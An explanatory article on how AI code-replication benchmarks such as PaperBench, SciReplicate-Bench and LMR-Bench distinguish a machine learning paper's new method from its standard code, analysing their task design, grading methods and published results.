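# Implementing a machine learning paper's new method versus its standard code

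## New and standard code in a machine learning paper

Machine learning researchers often publish code with a paper, and only some of that code is specific to the paper. *New-method code* implements the algorithm, loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) or architecture (the layout of a neural network) that the paper introduces. *Standard code* is common to many papers. It loads data, runs the training loop, reimplements older methods as baselines for comparison, computes metrics and runs the evaluation.

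The distinction between a paper's new method and its standard code matters when reading the results of AI replication tests, in which a language model receives a paper and has to write its code. A single overall score does not show whether a good result came from turning an unfamiliar idea into a working program or from writing data loaders and training loops, which programmers have written many times before.

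### One paper taken apart

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act to collect reward. The agent first learns from recordings of simulated robots that include no rewards. A user then specifies a task by giving the rewards for a few states (32 in the paper's experiments), and the agent must perform it without further training.

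The new idea is functional reward encoding, or FRE: a network that compresses a whole reward function into a vector, z. During training the program draws a random reward function η, evaluates it on 32 states from the recordings and feeds the state–reward pairs to an encoder, which outputs a probability distribution over z. A decoder network then receives z and has to predict the rewards at eight other states. Training maximises, on average,

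$$\sum_{k=1}^{8} \log q_\theta\big(\eta(s_k)\mid s_k, z\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(z\mid \text{32 pairs})\,\|\,u(z)\big)$$

The sum grows as the decoder's predictions improve. The subtracted term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a plain Gaussian, u(z), which discourages the encoder from storing unnecessary detail in z. Its weight, β, is 0.01. Before a reward enters the encoder's network, the code sorts it into one of 32 bins and looks up a learned vector for that bin.

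The contribution also includes the choice of random reward functions and a two-stage training procedure. Frans and colleagues mix goal-reaching rewards, random linear functions and small random neural networks in equal parts. They train the encoder until its loss settles, then freeze it while the agent learns to act.

To learn how to act, FRE uses an existing algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), with z added as an extra input to its networks. The authors write that any off-the-shelf method would work. The data and environments are also standard. An ant-like robot in a maze and a robot arm in a kitchen come from a public collection called D4RL, and two simulated walking and running bodies come from another, ExORL. The authors compare FRE with five older methods, over twenty evaluation episodes and five random seeds. Anyone replicating the paper would have to write or install all of this,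 though almost none of it is part of the paper's main contribution.

### The boundary is a judgement

IQL was itself new once. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, present it as their "main contribution". They were addressing a problem with learning from recordings: the usual update looks for the best action in each state, including actions that nobody ever recorded, and the network's guesses about those can be wildly optimistic. IQL avoids asking. It fits a value V to each state using only recorded actions and an asymmetric squared loss,

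$$L_2^\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where Q is the estimated value of a recorded action. With τ at 0.9, an error in which Q lies above V counts nine times as much as an equal error the other way, so V settles towards the better recorded actions.

A benchmark in 2021 would have counted those few lines as new-method code. In the FRE paper they are a borrowed component, because others had already written them, although the mathematics is the same. One of the paper's baselines, a goal-reaching variant of IQL, also uses them, and d3rlpy, a public reinforcement learning library, now includes IQL as a ready-made class.

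Code is harder to sort into new and standard when you look at it in more detail. FRE's encoder is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with the position information removed so that the order of the 32 pairs makes no difference. It could be called a new network or a standard one with a setting switched off. IQL with an extra input could also be called either new or off-the-shelf. Reasonable people could label these pieces differently, so any percentage for "new" code depends on how they label them.

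Standard code can also be hard to get right. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2023 paper, reports the effects of changing implementation choices in IQL. Five of the changes, including a different learning rate for the policy and the omission of reward normalisation, each cut total return by 14 to 17 percent. A model could therefore write recognisable IQL and still end up with a noticeably worse agent.

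### How the tests grade code

The code for a paper is normally in a *repository*, a folder of files that depend on one another. Frans, Park and colleagues' *Code for "Unsupervised Zero-Shot RL via Functional Reward Representations"* is a public example. To write one function in a repository, a programmer has to find out what the other files provide and what the function must return to them.

A *unit test* runs a piece of code on fixed inputs and compares the output with a known correct answer. This works well for a single function but poorly for a repository that a model has written from scratch, because nobody can know in advance how the model will name and divide its functions.

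*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) instead grades whole replications with a *rubric*, which is a weighted tree of requirements. Each requirement at the end of a branch, called a *leaf requirement*, passes or fails, and the score of each requirement higher up is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. PaperBench covers twenty papers, including FRE, and one of each paper's authors helped write its rubric. Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so PaperBench uses a *model judge*, a language model that reads the code and decides whether it meets a requirement. A model judge can assess code that has no matching unit test, but it can be wrong.

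The model under test usually works inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools, such as a command line and a file reader, and calls it repeatedly until it finishes or runs out of time. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

One complication in all of these tests is *underspecification*, the absence from a paper of details that its code needs. FRE's 32 reward bins are an example. Frans and colleagues write that the reward is "discretized according to magnitude", and their appendix lists 32 reward embeddings. The PaperBench rubric requires the code to rescale the reward to between 0 and 1, multiply by 32 and round down. If rewards run from −1 to 1, a reward of 0 becomes 0.5 and goes in bin 16. A reward of exactly 1 gives 32, which is outside a table numbered 0 to 31, so the code must also handle that case. A programmer with only the paper could choose bins of unequal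 width, which would fit the paper's wording but fail the requirement. To limit such cases, Starace and colleagues give the agent an addendum of clarifications from each paper's authors.

*Contamination* is the presence of a paper's code, or of a solution to the task, in a model's training data. A model trained on the FRE repository might reproduce the encoder without working it out from the paper. PaperBench's rules forbid agents from opening a paper's original code during a test, but they don't prevent a model from reproducing code it was trained on.

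### Three ways to isolate the new part

The most direct approach is to mask a function, which means deleting its body from a working repository and asking a model to rewrite it from the paper. For FRE, that could mean deleting the body of the encoder and leaving the data loading, IQL and evaluation in place. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) made 100 such tasks from 36 language-processing papers for *SciReplicate-Bench*. They first rewrote each repository to put the core algorithm in its own function, and they chose papers from 2024 to reduce the risk of contamination.

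Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LMR-BENCH*, also mask functions, in 28 tasks from 23 papers. A masked function need not be the new method, because evaluation metrics are one of the two most common categories, and a metric is usually standard code unless it is new in the paper. Masking also leaves all the surrounding code visible, so the model can read variable names, data shapes and helper functions written specifically for this method.

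Another approach is to start from a complete working program and describe a change to add. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The agent receives the training script behind one record and, in most versions of the task, a description of what the next record-holder changed. The running time of the agent's script then shows how much of the improvement the agent recovered. FRE would suit this design because its goal-reaching IQL baseline shares its codebase and network structure. An examiner could provide the baseline and describe the reward encoder as the change to add.

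The last approach keeps the whole replication and labels each requirement by type. PaperBench labels requirements by whether the judge checks that the code appears correct, that it ran, or that the results match. New and standard code can appear under any of these labels. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-Bench*, come closer to separating the two. They break 30 papers into 1,491 small claims about the implementation and label each as a numerical setting, a method or formula, an experimental protocol, or an ordering of steps. The protocol label covers datasets, baselines and metrics, so it is close to standard code.

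The method label is a looser fit for new-method code. Hu and colleagues used AI agents to draft the claims, and the instructions for the method category allowed standard components such as a transformer or AdamW, a widely used optimiser. The agents also had trouble telling a paper's own method from earlier work. In a paper on diffusion models, human reviewers deleted 6 of 12 drafted claims, mainly because the agent had mistaken a sampling procedure from an earlier paper for part of the new contribution. This suggests that new and borrowed methods are hard to tell apart even with the paper open, since authors describe both in the same notation.

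These benchmarks are a selection. Hu and colleagues list several others, including SciCode, which tests complex scientific algorithms, and PRBench, which covers physics papers.

### Two claims to test

Two claims about AI models are that they are weaker on new-method code than on standard code, and that their overall replication scores mostly reflect routine engineering. Either could be true without the other.

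Showing that a model is weaker on new-method code than on standard code requires scores on both. Suppose a model correctly rewrites four out of ten masked new methods. If it also correctly rewrites only four out of ten masked data loaders from the same repositories, it may struggle with research code in general rather than with new methods in particular.

A fair comparison would use the same models on the same papers, since models differ in strength and some papers are much clearer than others. It would also grade both kinds of code the same way. A unit test can fail a function over one wrong constant, while a judge reading the same function might pass it, so a gap between a unit-tested method and a judged data loader could come entirely from the difference in grading.

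The new and standard pieces of code also need to be matched for size. If a model gets each decision right 90 percent of the time, independently and regardless of whether the code is new or standard, it will get a piece with two decisions fully correct 81 percent of the time, but a piece with ten only about 35 percent of the time. If the new methods were the longer pieces, the model would seem worse at new code even though it was equally accurate on each decision. Hu and colleagues explain differences between their own categories in a similar way, noting that a numerical claim requires one value, whereas a protocol claim may require an entire baseline or dataset loader. Missing detail and familiarity from training data could cause similar gaps.

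Models can fail on standard code. In a pilot study for SA-Bench, Hu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the FRE paper with PaperBench's rubric, and the model's code met 113 of 306 requirements. It failed, for example, on the ExORL walking environment, which is about as standard as anything in the paper. The judge found descriptions of the evaluation tasks but no code to set up the environment. This is weak evidence about ability, because the run used all of its fifteen-minute limit and the agent may not have reached that part.

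*ReproAgent* (2026), which presents a system for replicating machine learning papers, describes the rubrics in PaperBench's code-only version as grading paper-specific methods, protocols and artifacts. This suggests that the rubrics don't measure only boilerplate, though protocols can include plenty of standard code. The FRE rubric has one branch for setting up datasets and environments and another for implementing the methods, so both standard and new code count toward the score.

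A rubric's weights do not show which kind of code earned a model its score. Suppose a rubric puts 70 percent of its weight on new-method code and 30 percent on standard code. A model that meets 10 percent of the new-method weight and 90 percent of the standard weight scores 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34, and nearly four-fifths of that score comes from standard code. A model that meets 34 percent of each also scores 0.34. Telling the two models apart requires the result for each requirement and a label marking that requirement as new or standard.

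## SciReplicate-Bench: writing one new algorithm inside the authors' repository

SciReplicate-Bench avoids mixing standard code and new methods in one score by leaving the standard code out of the task. The data loading, training loop and evaluation already work, and the model only has to write one function that carries out an algorithm from the paper. In Xiang and colleagues' main experiment, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote 39 correct functions out of 100. Much of the failure seems to have causes other than an inability to implement new ideas.

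### Building the tasks

Xiang and colleagues started with papers from 2024 language-processing conferences, including ACL, EMNLP and COLING. They kept papers that proposed a method and had a public GitHub repository with at least five stars. They then reviewed these by hand and rejected papers with messy code, unclear documentation, missing preprocessing steps or high computing requirements. Annotators installed each remaining repository, tried to reproduce its experiments, and excluded any broken repository they couldn't repair.

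Most of these papers describe several algorithmic components, often one per subsection. The annotators matched each component to its code, then reorganised the repository so that each component had its own function. They excluded papers whose code was too scattered for this.

They also fixed the random seeds and replaced operations whose order can vary, such as going through an unordered set, because otherwise a correct function could return different results on each run. For each function, they then wrote a script to compare outputs and ten test cases from the repository's original data. Annotation took about 12 hours per paper.

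The 36 papers yielded nearly three tasks each on average. The tasks include loss functions, network components, search procedures, and methods for representing text and for extracting and combining information. Some are probably supporting parts of a method rather than its main idea. The selection also favours well-kept repositories, and replicating a paper without usable code would be messier.

### One task, from formula to test

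To illustrate the process, Xiang and colleagues print an agent's notes on an algorithm called "consistency enhancement". The formulas in those notes match a method from an earlier paper with the same first author. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, start from a known weakness of language models. A model can pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, but its answer may change when the same examples come in a different order. The 2024 method fine-tunes the model on batches of prompts that contain the same examples in different orders, and it includes a loss that penalises disagreement between them. For a batch of m prompts the loss is

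$$\mathcal{L}_{con} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(1-\cos(H[i,-1],\,H_a)\big), \qquad H_a = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H[i,-1]$$

Here H[i,−1] is the vector that the network computes for the last token (word or piece of a word) of prompt i, and H_a is the average of those vectors. Each prompt adds to the loss one minus the cosine of the angle between its vector and the average. If all the vectors point the same way, the loss is zero.

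The model receives the subsection's source in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most machine learning papers. It also receives the function's definition, with a description of each input and output. It can then search for more information through a scaffold called Sci-Reproducer, which divides the work between two agents.

The Paper Agent starts with the subsection and a list of the paper's section titles. It can query the whole paper, open a particular section or look something up in a cited work. When it judges that it has enough information, it writes notes. The printed notes record that H contains the outputs of the network's last self-attention layer, and give its dimensions. They also give the rank of LoRA, the fine-tuning technique, as 8, which has no effect on this loss. The rest mostly restates the formula from the subsection.

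The Code Agent receives the notes and the LaTeX. It can open files in the repository, look up a function or class by name, and search the web. After the agent writes the function, the scaffold inserts it into the original file, runs it, and returns any error messages so the agent can try again. The finished function must reproduce the original's output on the ten test cases.

A function can fail the test through a small slip, such as averaging the loss over the prompts when it should sum. Suppose a batch has two prompts, with last-token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), each vector's cosine with that average is about 0.707, and the summed loss is about 0.586. The function with the slip returns 0.293 and fails. In training, the same slip would only halve the weight of the loss, which a user can change anyway.

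### Scoring the code and the reasoning

*Execution accuracy* is the share of tasks in which the model's function matches the reference output on every test case.

*Reasoning graph accuracy* is meant to measure whether the model understood the algorithm, even if its code fails. The model is prompted to divide its function into snippets and put a comment above each one explaining which step of the paper it carries out. Each snippet with its comment becomes a node in a graph. A link joins two nodes when one snippet uses a variable that the other defined or last changed. For the consistency loss, a reference graph might have three nodes: collect the last-token vectors, average them, and add up the cosine terms. Both later steps use the collected vectors, and the final sum also uses the average, so there would be three links.

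GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then pairs the steps in the model's comments with the steps in the reference comments. A link counts if both of its steps have a partner and a search of the model's own graph finds the corresponding connection. The score adds up the significance s of the matched nodes, N_m, and the matched links, E_m:

$$S_r = \sum_{n_i \in N_m} s_i^{n} + \sum_{e_j \in E_m} s_j^{e}$$

A node's significance depends on the complexity of its code, measured by things like the number of lines, function calls and arithmetic operations. A link's significance is the product of its two nodes' significance values. Xiang and colleagues normalise both, so that missing the central computation lowers the score much more than missing a trivial step.

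Xiang and colleagues interpret a high reasoning graph score with low execution accuracy as a sign that a model knows what the algorithm does but can't code it. The reasoning score is lenient, though, because GPT-4o matches steps using only the code comments, and the model being tested is instructed to keep implementation details out of them. The faulty function that averages over prompts could have exactly the same comments as a correct one.

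Each comment must also refer to functionality in the LaTeX, which the model can see, so a careful paraphrase of the paper could score well. A high score is decent evidence that a model has found the main steps and put them in a sensible order, but much weaker evidence that it has understood every detail the code needs.

### Results with and without the agents

Xiang and colleagues tested five ordinary models and o3-mini, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. They ran o3-mini at three levels of effort. Each model attempted the tasks with no agent, with one of the two agents, and with both. The table gives execution accuracy.

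| Model | No agent | Paper Agent | Code Agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
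| o3-mini, high effort | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.210 | 0.235 |

Without agents, no model got more than 8 functions right, yet reasoning graph accuracy averaged 0.731. With both agents, that average rose only to about 0.79, while execution accuracy more than quadrupled.

The no-agent result is weak evidence of how well models handle new ideas, because in that setting they can't see the repository. They get the formula and a description of the inputs and outputs, but they don't know which helper functions exist or how to call them. A human programmer would have the same difficulty without that information. Of the same-file helpers that the reference code uses, the models used about 5 percent on average without agents and about 53 percent with both agents.

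Access to the repository brought most of the improvement. The Code Agent alone raised average execution accuracy by 0.156, and both agents together raised it by 0.181. The Paper Agent alone made no visible difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved most with both agents, going from 32 correct functions to 39. Every setting included the subsection that describes the algorithm, so the Paper Agent's small effect reflects only the value of information elsewhere in the paper or in the works it cites.

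Error rates follow a similar pattern. Xiang and colleagues count "syntax errors" in 80.3 percent of outputs without agents, 83.3 percent with only the Paper Agent, 29.4 percent with only the Code Agent, and 24.9 percent with both. They use the term loosely. A syntax error is normally a breach of the programming language's grammar, but they attribute most of the remaining cases to incorrect use of the repository's own code. Such errors could occur as easily with a data loader as with a new loss function.

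With both agents, about a quarter of the functions had these errors and a little under a quarter passed. The remaining half apparently ran but gave a wrong answer, so getting the code to run is only part of the problem.

Among functions without such errors, the pass rate rose only from about 27 percent with no agent to 31 percent with both. The published averages are consistent with two explanations. The agents may have helped models produce working code without making the algorithm more accurate. Or the few functions that ran without agents may have been the easiest, in which case a similar pass rate on a harder mix would be real progress.

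The results for o3-mini also show how much the score depends on using the repository. With no agent, o3-mini on low effort had the highest score. With both agents, its high-effort version finished last, one task behind GPT-4o-mini. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to what they call overthinking, in which the model reasons at length instead of looking things up. Over the 100 tasks, the ordinary models opened repository files an average of about 210 times, and the o3-mini versions 25 times. The o3-mini versions also ran their code more often, which suggests that they were using trial and error to fix mistakes that reading the right file might have prevented.

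### Supplying the missing details

Half of the functions ran but gave wrong answers. The models may have misunderstood the algorithms, or the papers may not have contained enough information. To find out, the annotators compared each reference function with its description and wrote down everything the description omitted or contradicted. Xiang and colleagues gave these notes to three models, which still had both agents.

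DeepSeek-V3 rose from 0.22 to 0.47, well above the best score any model achieved without the notes. Missing information was clearly a major obstacle for this model. GPT-4o-mini rose only from 0.17 to 0.22, and o3-mini on low effort from 0.18 to 0.22. With 100 tasks, a score near 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.04, so these gains of four or five tasks could easily be chance.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that failures come largely from missing or inconsistent descriptions. Their experiment supports this for one of the three models tested. Something else limited the other two. For o3-mini, it may again have been the repository, since even with the notes it used only about a quarter of the same-file helpers in the reference code, compared with about two-thirds for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 still failed 53 tasks with the notes, so the omissions the annotators found can't explain all the failures.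 The experiment did not include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model.

The missing details fall into four groups:

- *Hyperparameters and configuration*, such as thresholds, batch sizes, the number of clusters or the choice of distance measure.
- *Numerical stability*, such as clamping extreme values or avoiding division by zero.
- *Implementation logic*, such as how to split the data, where to apply dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) and how to treat unusual inputs.
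- *Coding strategy*, such as caching, retrying after a failure or deciding when to stop early.

A programmer can usually find hyperparameters in the paper, in related work or in the repository's configuration files. According to Xiang and colleagues, the other three groups (numerical stability, implementation logic and coding strategy) require familiarity with general machine learning conventions. That makes them closer to standard code than to the new idea, so a model could fail a new-method task because of a routine choice inside the function.

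Suppose an algorithm takes the logarithm of a probability that may be zero. Programmers usually add a small constant first as a safeguard. If the probability is zero, a constant of 0.000001 gives about −13.8, and 0.000000001 gives about −20.7. Both constants are reasonable, and the choice is unrelated to the paper's contribution. A programmer who knows the convention still wouldn't know from it which constant the authors picked.

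Even a complete description wouldn't remove every false failure. Xiang and colleagues point out that a programmer can calculate cross-entropy, a standard loss, with a ready-made PyTorch function or write the calculation by hand, and that such choices can produce slightly different outputs. They don't report how many functions failed for this reason, or how many failures each kind of missing detail caused, so we can't tell whether the routine share of the failures is large or small.

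Xiang and colleagues suggest that models could fill some of these gaps by studying the code of similar algorithms. *ReproAgent* is a later system built partly on this idea. It searches the repositories of related work, including papers that the target paper cites, and attaches relevant code to the requirements it might help with. For example, the code might supply an update rule that the target paper borrows without restating. This helps with conventions that a research community shares, but it can't recover the authors' own habits if they never published them.

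### The missing comparison

All 100 tasks come from algorithms that papers describe. Without a matching set of standard functions, the 0.39 score can't show that models are weaker on new methods than on routine code. Annotators could build such a set from the same 36 repositories by removing functions that, say, load batches of data or compute an ordinary accuracy metric, and giving each one the same kind of description and ten test cases.

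There is no human score either. A skilled programmer with the paper and the repository might also fail many of the tests, since they couldn't work out a threshold that neither one states. A human score would show how far below 1.0 the realistic ceiling is.

A new algorithm also contains standard operations. The consistency loss consists of an average, a cosine and a sum, all of which any model of this period could write. The 2024 paper adds the idea of applying them to the last token of reordered prompts. If a model fails this task, the cause might be the new idea, the handling of the repository's data structures or a mistake in ordinary arithmetic, and execution accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

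### Newer models

The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. The SciReplicate-Bench project page gives no results for newer models, and no published rerun with 2026 models is known. The 0.39 shows what one generation of models could do with one scaffold, so quoting it as a current limit would be a mistake.

The closest recent evidence comes from a different kind of test, *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten configurations of frontier agents 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The agents had to turn published scientific claims into working experiments and produce evidence that others could check. The best configuration earned a partial score of 59.08 percent but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98 percent). On 71 tasks, no configuration achieved a full reproduction.

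These agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but were weakest at validating the results. The gap between partial and full credit resembles the gap between reasoning graph accuracy and execution accuracy, because an attempt can get most of an experiment right and still fail a strict test. However, the tasks require whole workflows in many sciences, so the 13.98 percent can't be used as a new score on single functions.

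A rerun of SciReplicate-Bench today would also have a contamination problem. Choosing papers from 2024 was already an imperfect safeguard for a model released in 2025. The Code Agent's web search could have leaked the original code too, since Xiang and colleagues describe no filter blocking the repositories that contain it. This probably mattered little, because the ordinary models averaged only about 17 web searches over all 100 tasks and o3-mini made none. For models trained in 2026, the original code has had much more time to enter the training data. A high score from one of them could reflect memory as much as skill, so a fair repeat would need new papers, each of which takes about 12 hours to annotate.

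## LMR-Bench: restoring removed functions in language modelling papers

LMR-Bench masks functions the same way as SciReplicate-Bench, and the scores are similar. The best models passed 12 of 28 tasks. But Yan and colleagues looked more closely at the failures. They sorted them by cause, had human experts and a model grade the same code, and repeated the test without the repository.

### How the tasks work

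Twelve researchers chose 23 papers from the preceding five years. Each paper had to propose a method, describe it in enough detail to implement, and have an official repository that still worked. As in SciReplicate-Bench, the researchers moved the chosen algorithm into its own function where necessary. They then removed the function's code, left comments on its purpose, inputs, outputs and dependencies, and wrote an instruction for the model.

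One task uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method for training a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The instruction asks for the DPO loss and lets the model ignore three optional settings. What remains is essentially one formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\Big]\Big)$$

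Here π(y_w) is the probability the model gives to the preferred answer, and π(y_l) is the probability it gives to the rejected one. The reference probabilities, π_ref, come from a second model that doesn't change during training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference in brackets. The loss falls as the trained model favours the preferred answer more than the reference model does.

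Each task has about three unit tests, with inputs from the paper's original data, and a function has to pass all of them. For a loss, the test measures how far the computed value is from the correct one. For a prompt-writing task, the test accepts any text similar enough to the reference.

GPT-4.1 also judges each function against the authors' code and puts it in one of three classes: wrong logic, right logic but mistakes in the code, or fully correct. Human experts sorted the functions using the same classes.

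### Direct prompting against an agent

Yan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models in two ways. With direct prompting, the model received the text of the paper, the file with the missing function, and any related code from other files. In OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold, it received a folder with the paper's PDF and the repository, and had to find what it needed.

The table gives the number of tasks out of 28. If a function is in neither the "fully correct" nor the "logic wrong" column, its logic was right but its code was faulty.

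| Model and setting | Passed unit tests | Judge: fully correct | Judge: logic wrong | Humans: fully correct | Humans: logic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 11 (39.3%) | 5 | 20 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 12 (42.9%) | 2 | 18 | 9 | 11 |
| o4-mini, direct | 12 (42.9%) | 7 | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 7 (25.0%) | 2 | 24 | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1, OpenHands | 9 (32.1%) | 5 | 19 | 9 | 12 |
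| o4-mini, OpenHands | 10 (35.7%) | 10 | 14 | 11 | 11 |

Percentages make these gaps look larger than they are. The drop from 42.9 to 35.7 percent for o4-mini is two tasks, and the standard error of a score near 40 percent on 28 tasks is about nine percentage points, or two and a half tasks. All three models passed fewer tests in OpenHands, with a combined total of 26 against 35, which is somewhat better evidence that the scaffold hurt performance. But the models all attempted the same tasks, so a few awkward ones could have caused all three drops.

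The other graders found no drop. The human experts marked 26 functions as fully correct in each setting, and the judge marked 14 with direct prompting and 17 with OpenHands.

### Why the graders disagreed

Across all six rows, the functions passed the unit tests 61 times out of 168. The human experts called 52 functions fully correct, and the judge only 31.

Yan and colleagues attribute much of this to algorithms that have several valid implementations. For the DPO loss, for example, the original code compares the preferred answer with the rejected one under each model, then subtracts one result from the other. A programmer could instead compare the two models on each answer first, as the formula above does. The outputs are the same, apart from rounding, but the code looks different. The judge sees both versions side by side, with instructions to look for subtle deviations, and seems to give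 too much weight to surface similarity.

The judge sometimes rejected code that passed the tests. GPT-4o in OpenHands passed the tests on seven tasks, but the judge found acceptable logic in only four of its functions. At least three functions therefore passed every test even though the judge rated their core algorithm as wrong. The judge may have been mistaken, or three test cases may have been too few to expose a real fault.

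The human experts were more flexible than the judge, and sometimes too flexible. According to Yan and colleagues, the experts often accepted the logic of unfamiliar but plausible code even when its output was wrong. The experts and the judge chose the same class 62.5 percent of the time, compared with about 39 percent if both had assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. They directly contradicted each other in 9.5 percent of cases, and in nearly all of these the experts accepted code that the judge rejected.

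The judge's verdicts also depended on the labels available. When Yan and colleagues reduced the three classes to "completely correct" and "not completely correct", GPT-4.1's count of correct functions rose from two to six with direct prompting and from five to eight in OpenHands. No other count changed by more than one. The change in labels moved GPT-4.1's score by more than the gap between any two models on the unit tests with direct prompting. Yan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 was biased when judging its own code.

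When an algorithm has several valid implementations, unit tests are the fairer of the two automatic methods because they check only the code's output. They can still miss faults in code that no test runs. For example, one LMR-Bench function has a setting that selects between two versions of a loss, and tests that use only the default would pass a function that lacks the other version. A judge reading the code could notice the missing version, which is a reason to use both methods.

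### What went wrong

The OpenHands agents failed the unit tests in 58 of 84 runs. Yan and colleagues sort the failures into five causes, and their percentages correspond exactly to whole numbers of runs out of 58:

- *Incomplete comprehension* (43.1 percent, or 25 runs): the agent grasped the general idea but not the details needed to code it.
- *Fragile code* (27.6 percent, 16 runs): the function had syntax errors, logical mistakes or unhandled edge cases.
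- *Failure to find code in other files* (13.8 percent, 8 runs): the agent missed a constant, helper function or class that it needed.
- *Failure to read the paper* (10.3 percent, 6 runs): symbols went missing or changed order when the agent extracted text from the PDF.
- *Policy errors* (5.2 percent, 3 runs): the agent's prompts triggered the model's safety restrictions or confused it about the task.

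At face value, the 25 comprehension failures concern the new idea, and the 24 runs with fragile code or missed files concern routine engineering, so the two kinds of failure are almost equally common. PDF extraction is also routine, but when it fails, the model doesn't receive the new formula intact. The policy errors concern neither the new method's code nor the routine code.

The examples Yan and colleagues print don't fit this division well. Their example of incomplete comprehension is the DPO task, where o4-mini divided by β instead of multiplying. If β is 0.1 and the difference in brackets is 0.5, the correct loss is about 0.668, but the agent's function returns about 0.007. This is clearly an error in the new method, but a standard habit may have caused it, since the function's comments call β a "temperature" and machine learning code normally divides by a temperature.

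The example of fragile code comes from a variant of DPO called TDPO. Yan and colleagues fault GPT-4o for ignoring the switch between the method's two versions. GPT-4o's function also applies σ to each answer's score separately, whereas the original code applies it to the difference between the two scores. That looks like a failure to implement the method's central idea, although the label "fragile code" suggests careless programming.

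The example of missed code comes from SimPO, another method for learning from preferences. Its loss needs two constants, which the paper's code stores in the class that contains the function. The agent left one out and made up a value of 1.0 for the other. It also made an unrelated mistake by averaging the scores of a whole batch of answers into a single number.

The example of a failed reading involves a paper that introduces a form of attention, the operation by which a language model weighs earlier parts of a text. The new version saves computation by covering only selected blocks of text and a window of nearby words. The agent's function accepts the list of selected blocks as an input but never uses it. Instead, it computes ordinary attention over the whole text twice and adds the results. The cause might be a garbled formula, or the model might have fallen back on the more familiar standard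 version.

In all four examples, the agent got the paper's own computation wrong, however the failure was labelled. If these examples are typical, new-method errors make up well over 43 percent of the failures. But the comprehension category includes details that a paper only implies, such as when to stop or how to set initial values, and some of those failures are due to underspecification. The published percentages are too imprecise to show whether new ideas or routine engineering caused more of the failures.

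### The repository made little difference

In SciReplicate-Bench, access to the repository brought most of the improvement. Yan and colleagues tested the effect of repository access by giving the OpenHands agents only the paper, and then the paper with just the file that contained the missing function. The three models passed a total of 26 tests in each of these settings, the same as with the full repository. Individual models' scores changed by only one task between settings.

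Yan and colleagues suggest that most of the functions need little from other files. If so, LMR-Bench separates an algorithm from its surrounding code better than SciReplicate-Bench does, and a model's skill at navigating repositories affects its score less. Unfamiliar helper functions are then less likely to explain the low pass rates, though fragile code could still account for many failures.

This result also casts doubt on another of their findings. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of success. Agents succeeded more often in repositories with deeply nested folders (coefficient 0.80, p = 0.001) and less often in those where folders split into many subfolders (−0.68, p = 0.003). If the factors are on a standardised scale, as their similar standard errors suggest, an increase of one standard deviation in depth roughly doubled the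 odds of success, and the same increase in branching halved them.

Yan and colleagues conclude that deep, narrow folder structures help agents write correct code. But removing the folders left the total number of passes unchanged, so the structure probably wasn't the cause. Deep repositories may have contained easier or better-known functions. The tasks also come from only 23 papers, and several runs share each repository. Treating those runs as independent would make the p-values too small.

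Function length was not statistically significant (−0.35, p = 0.12), but it could still matter. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.79 to 0.09, or from a 55 percent cut in the odds to a 10 percent increase. The measure is also ambiguous, since Yan and colleagues describe it as the number of lines in the "goal function file", which could mean the whole file.

### How new are the functions?

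Seven of the 28 tasks concern training objectives and optimisation, and five concern evaluation metrics. Information extraction, data augmentation, decoding and interpretability have three tasks each. The remaining four cover network components, text representations and prompts.

The annotators were supposed to choose algorithms that the paper presents, but Yan and colleagues don't say which of the five metrics are new, and they publish no pass rates by category. With direct prompting, o4-mini passed 12 of the 28 tasks. Its pass rate on the 23 tasks that aren't metrics could be anywhere from 30 percent (7 tasks), if it passed all five metrics, to 52 percent (12 tasks), if it passed none of them.

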